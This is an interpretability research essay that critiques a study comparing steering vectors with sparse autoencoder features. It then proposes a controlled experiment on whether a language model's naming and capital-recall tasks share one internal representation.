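Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector represents a concept, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for that concept should be among the strongest when the vector goes through the SAE. That feature reached the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts.

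The steering worked, so the null result shows only a mismatch between the vectors and the SAE features, and the SAE may be at fault. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) found that steering vectors are much shorter than the activations SAEs are trained on, so $W_{\mathrm{enc}}h$ is small and the offset largely determines which features appear. Making the vectors longer doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary activations share some components whatever the text, and subtracting one average from another to make a steering vector removes them.

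SAEs also learn different features depending on how researchers train them, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out. One SAE might have one broad feature for a concept where another has several narrower ones, so a search for one particular feature could miss a good match. But the paper predicts that larger SAEs will recover stable features at both levels if researchers choose the sparsity well.

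A positive control would make Shukla's result easier to interpret. A researcher could add a feature's own direction to ordinary activity at a normal strength and check that the feature appears in the SAE's top 20. Adding a steering vector $v$ to ordinary activity $h$ and comparing the features of $h + v$ with those of $h$ would also test the steering vectors more fairly, because it would keep the common components that the SAE was trained on.

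Shukla presents the study as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but the hypothesis is too general for one experiment to refute. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that it is falsifiable only for a specified feature, model, location in the model and set of data. Shukla's result counts against the claim that these steering vectors match these SAE features in Gemma. The study doesn't test whether the model uses the same direction across several tasks.

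### When reports and inferences disagree

A swap can change what the model says about a concept, what it infers from the concept, both or neither. Each kind of failure damages a different version of the sharing claim:

| Result of the swap | Version of the claim it damages | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The report changes, but the inference does not | Naming and inference read this direction | They share a part of the concept that the direction misses |
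| The inference changes, but the report does not | Whatever the model reasons with, it can also report | Several inference tasks share the concept |
| Neither changes | The model uses this direction at the edited positions and layers | Almost any form of sharing |

An incomplete edit can produce the first result, as happened when changing "Canada" to "Australia" left the capital as "Ottawa". The result is evidence against the claim that a single word's direction is the shared representation, but a broader claim about how the model represents the country could still be true.

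The second result counts against the workspace account in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which the model reasons silently with the same representations it uses for reports. It doesn't count against sharing among inference tasks. If one swap changes the model's answers about the capital, the language and the currency, those three tasks may share a representation even if the model can't name the country.

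A model may also fail to report a representation because of how it was prompted. In *Latent Introspection*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected only 0.3% of earlier injections with the original prompt. When it was also given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Testing only the original prompt would have suggested that the model couldn't report the injections.

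When neither answer changes, the edit may not have worked at all. The failures with number words are therefore weak evidence, since no other edit showed that those tasks depend on a number the researchers could change.

A researcher has to compare the two success rates directly before claiming either of the mixed results. Suppose a swap changes 12 of 20 names and 7 of 20 capitals in separate trials. With a pass mark of 50%, the swap passes on the naming task and fails on the capital task. But the 95% interval for the 25-percentage-point difference runs from about −5 to 55, so the swap may work equally well on both.

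### A test whose null result would count

A better test would look for a separate direction that changes the answer the first direction does not change. Researchers could use 60 pairs of countries, with no country in more than one pair, and questions that describe a country without naming it. Before any edit, the model would have to name every country correctly and give its capital and currency.

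For each pair, they would find one direction from questions that ask for the country's name and another from questions that ask for its capital. They would test both on new wordings. They would choose the layers, positions and strength on other countries, and record those choices and the following pass marks before the main test:

- The naming direction changes at least 48 of the 60 names.
- The capital direction changes at least 48 of the 60 capitals, at layers where swapping the names of the capitals does not yet work.
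- A random edit of the same size changes almost nothing, and neither direction affects questions about a third country.

The second mark is the main reason a null result is informative. It shows that the model knows the capitals and that an edit of this size, at these positions and layers, can change its answers despite any backup copies. The restriction on layers guards against using a direction that simply contains the new answer.

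The main test would then apply the naming direction to 60 capital questions. If the two tasks share a representation, and this direction changes at least 80% of the names, it should also change far more than 20% of the capitals. Six or fewer changed capitals would exclude a true rate of 20% or higher at the 5% significance level. If the true rate was 5%, perhaps because the edit occasionally disturbs the model, the test would give six or fewer changes about 97% of the time. If the true rate was 50%, so few changes would be almost impossible.

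If all the controls passed, six or fewer successes would be good evidence that naming a country and recalling its capital do not depend on the same direction. If any control failed, the same count would be inconclusive. The researchers should also test the capital direction on the naming questions, since transfer might work only one way.

The currency questions would help show whether the tasks are all separate or only naming is separate from the other two. If intervening on the capital direction changes the model's currency answers but not its naming answers, the two inference tasks share a representation that naming does not use. If it changes only the capital answers, and intervening on a direction found from currency questions changes only the currency answers, each task appears to have its own representation.
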